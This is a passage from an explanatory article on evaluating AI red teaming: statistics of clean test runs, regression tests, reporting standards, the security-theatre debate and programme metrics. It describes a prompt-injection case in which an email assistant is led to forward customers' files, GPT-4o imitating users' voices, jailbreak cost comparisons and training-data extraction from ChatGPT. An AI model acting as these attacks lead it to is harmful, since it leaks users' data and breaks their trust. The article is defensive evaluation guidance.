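Kaur expresses this with two probabilities. Let *q*₁ be the chance that a campaign succeeds against a system with an unacceptable risk, and *q*₀ the chance that it succeeds against a system with an acceptable one. A clean result multiplies the odds that the risk is unacceptable by (1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀). If *q*₁ is 90% and *q*₀ is 10%, the odds fall to a ninth. If *q*₀ is 85% instead, they fall by only a third, because the campaign rarely fails against either system. *q*₀ is hard to estimate, since the team needs a system it already knows to be acceptable.

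A test of a few hundred prompts that finds no harmful replies can still support claims about common failures, but not rare ones. By Kaur's method, 520 independent prompts with no harmful replies favour a harm rate of 0.5% over 1% by nearly 14 to 1. The same result favours a rate of 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1.

### Turning findings into tests

A finding is more useful when the company can easily check for it again. For example, after testers caught GPT-4o imitating users' voices, OpenAI used their data to help build tests that detect when the model departs from its preset voice, according to Ahmad and colleagues.

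For the forwarding weakness, the email assistant's team could proceed like this:

1. Save the original attack exactly, with the mailbox contents, the customer's request, the product version and the evidence of success.
2. Write 40 variations. They should differ in form as well as wording, so some should use calendar invitations, attachments or other languages.
3. Hold back 20 of the variations from the engineers who write the repair.
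4. Add ordinary requests that should still work. Otherwise, an assistant that refuses to forward anything would pass.
5. Set a pass rule before anyone sees the results.
6. Run the tests after every change to the model, instructions, filters or permissions.

The pass rule should depend on the harm. If the harm is a forwarded file, a program should check the mail log instead of looking for a refusal in the reply. A precise rule can still measure the wrong thing. Chouldechova and colleagues show this with a deliberately silly rule that counts a reply as harmful if it contains the word "hibiscus".

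For a Critical weakness, the company might allow no successful attacks. It still needs enough runs that the assistant is unlikely to pass by luck. The table gives the number of independent runs needed for less than a 5% chance of seeing no successful attacks if the repair has changed nothing.

| Success rate before the repair | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 30% | 9 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

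#### When the test passes but the weakness remains

Engineers can repair the recorded attack without repairing its cause. Suppose they first try a filter that looks for phrases from the attacks they have seen, and then try requiring the customer's approval for every new address. Running each attack ten times might give these invented results:

| Attacks | Successes before repair | With the filter | With customer approval |
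|---|---|---|---|
| Original (10 runs) | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 variations the engineers saw (200 runs) | 90 | 4 | 0 |
| 20 held-back variations (200 runs) | 84 | 71 | 0 |

The filter blocks the original and nearly all the familiar variations, but has little effect on the unfamiliar ones. Kaur recommends measuring this gap with whole types of attack that the developer hasn't seen, and reporting it. A test made only of new wordings could miss the gap.

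Held-back tests lose their value once engineers have studied them, so the red team has to keep writing new ones. The old ones are still worth keeping because a later change may bring a weakness back. *Reality Check* (2025) recommends periodic red teaming to see whether updates have weakened earlier fixes or created new vulnerabilities.

Tests can also go stale when the product changes. If a new mail filter quarantines every test message, the attacks never reach the assistant and all the tests pass. The team can catch this by keeping a deliberately vulnerable copy of the assistant behind the same filters. If the attacks stop working there too, the test is probably broken.

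### What a report must disclose

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined six red-team exercises and 104 research papers, and found no standard for reporting results. Only three of the six exercises had published specific examples of harmful behaviour, and none had published its full cost. A report on the email assistant should contain at least the following:

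| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Target version | Assistant 2.3, with the model's dated version and settings |
| Safeguards | Incoming-mail filter on, customer approval off |
| Testers | Five employees, including one from the product team; no outsiders |
| Instructions | The full text, with the ranked list of harms |
| Attack budget | 300 working hours, 10,000 automated attempts and 400 manual ones |
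| Judge | A program for the mail log and a model for summaries, with the error rates of both |
| Findings by severity | One Critical and two Important, with success rates and the state of each repair |
| Not tested | Attachments, mail in Korean and attacks lasting several weeks |

The last row matters because red teaming "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed", as Feffer and colleagues write in their 2026 study of instructions. If publishing the exact instructions would help attackers, the researchers suggest describing features such as the harms named and whether the instructions included examples.

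Success rates also need a clear unit. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which says four of 328 prompts produced a reply more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five replies to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but didn't say how many were harmful. Readers can calculate that about 1.2% of prompts produced a harmful reply, but not how often a user would receive one. In a preliminary review of nine developers' documents, Kaur found only one harm rate with exact figures for both failures and trials.

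#### The question bank

The 2024 survey also includes a bank of questions to ask before, during and after an exercise. Many correspond to rows in the table, but others test whether the exercise made sense:

- **Before:** Why did this weakness take priority over others? How much risk is acceptable? What blind spots might the team have?
- **During:** Do the testers' resources match those of a real attacker? Why is the team using these automated tools?
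- **Afterwards:** Who will see the report, and why is anything missing from it? Who is responsible for each repair, and how will anyone know that it worked?

The question about resources would expose a weakness in the ten-day sprint, because a real scammer could spend months gaining a customer's trust. Feffer and colleagues present the question bank as a starting point and leave its evaluation to later research. A company could answer every question and still choose poor attacks, but outsiders would have a better chance of noticing.

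### Is red teaming security theatre?

The 2024 survey argues that when companies offer red teaming as an answer to every concern about AI, it comes close to security theatre, a precaution that reassures people without making them much safer. The purpose of the red teaming was often vague, and readers often couldn't tell what happened after a team found a problem. All six exercises found harmful or risky behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model.

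*Security practices in AI development* (2025) argues that because developers can choose which threats to test, they can point to red teaming whenever the public is worried, whether or not it addresses the worry.

In all six exercises that Feffer and colleagues surveyed, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They therefore want companies to keep doing it, alongside audits and other tests. Ahmad and colleagues cite the survey and agree that red teaming is not a cure-all, but CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, still called it an important tool in 2025.

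Others propose changes to how companies do red teaming. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) favours large-scale public testing by outsiders, which would reduce the developer's control over what gets tested. Majumdar and colleagues want red teaming at every stage of a system's life and warn that it becomes "performative" if nobody tracks the problems and checks the repairs.

The release decisions are weaker evidence than they seem, because a company might reasonably fix a problem and then release the product, and all six exercises took place in 2023 or earlier. But the criticism applies to any exercise whose findings couldn't have changed anything. A company can answer it by showing which findings it had agreed in advance would delay the release, what the team found, and what the company did about those findings.

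### Measuring the programme

A company that runs several sprints also needs to know whether the whole programme is working. Four measures are useful, but each can mislead.

#### Distinct severe findings per unit of cost

If a sprint costs $60,000 and finds three severe weaknesses, the cost per severe weakness is $20,000. This is a better measure than the number of successful attacks, because 131 versions of the forwarding attack count as one weakness. But a team can lower the figure by splitting one weakness into several or by rating minor problems as severe. The figure also rises as the product gets safer, because there are fewer severe weaknesses to find.

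Testers can instead estimate how much an attack would cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. If that cost rises after a repair, the product has probably become harder to attack. However, the estimate depends on the attack methods used, and a cheaper method may appear at any time.

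#### Time to repair

The researchers who extracted training data from ChatGPT published their paper 90 days after telling OpenAI. According to the 2024 survey, OpenAI changed the product only when the paper came out. Outside testers often have little influence over such delays. Gleave says in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers dispute the severity of findings and set their own timetables for repairs.

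Measuring repair time can encourage a company to choose a quick repair over one that works. A phrase filter might take a day to add and an approval step three weeks, but only the approval step stops the attacks held back for testing. Repair time should therefore be counted until a red teamer has tried and failed to get around the repair. The average should also include findings that are still open, because otherwise a company could lower it by never repairing the difficult ones.

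#### Recurrence

The recurrence rate is the share of repaired weaknesses that later return. If two of 20 come back within a year, the rate is 10%. A low rate may mean the repairs are good, or that the tests only replay the original wording. A high rate may mean the team has become better at recognising an old weakness in a new form. The company should keep the same rules for grouping findings from year to year and record which test detected each recurrence.

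#### Failures later found by outsiders

Customers, researchers and attackers may find weaknesses the red team missed. Suppose the team finds 12 weaknesses in a year and outsiders report five, three of which the team already knew about. If the outsiders' five are a fair sample, the team found about 60% of all weaknesses. The total would then be about 20, with about six still undiscovered.

An estimate from five reports is very rough and probably too optimistic, because outsiders and the red team are likely to try many of the same well-known attacks. The number of reports also depends on how many people are looking and whether they have a reason to tell the company. Criminals who find a good attack will probably keep it to themselves. A new product with few users may receive no reports, while a popular one with a generous bug bounty may receive dozens.
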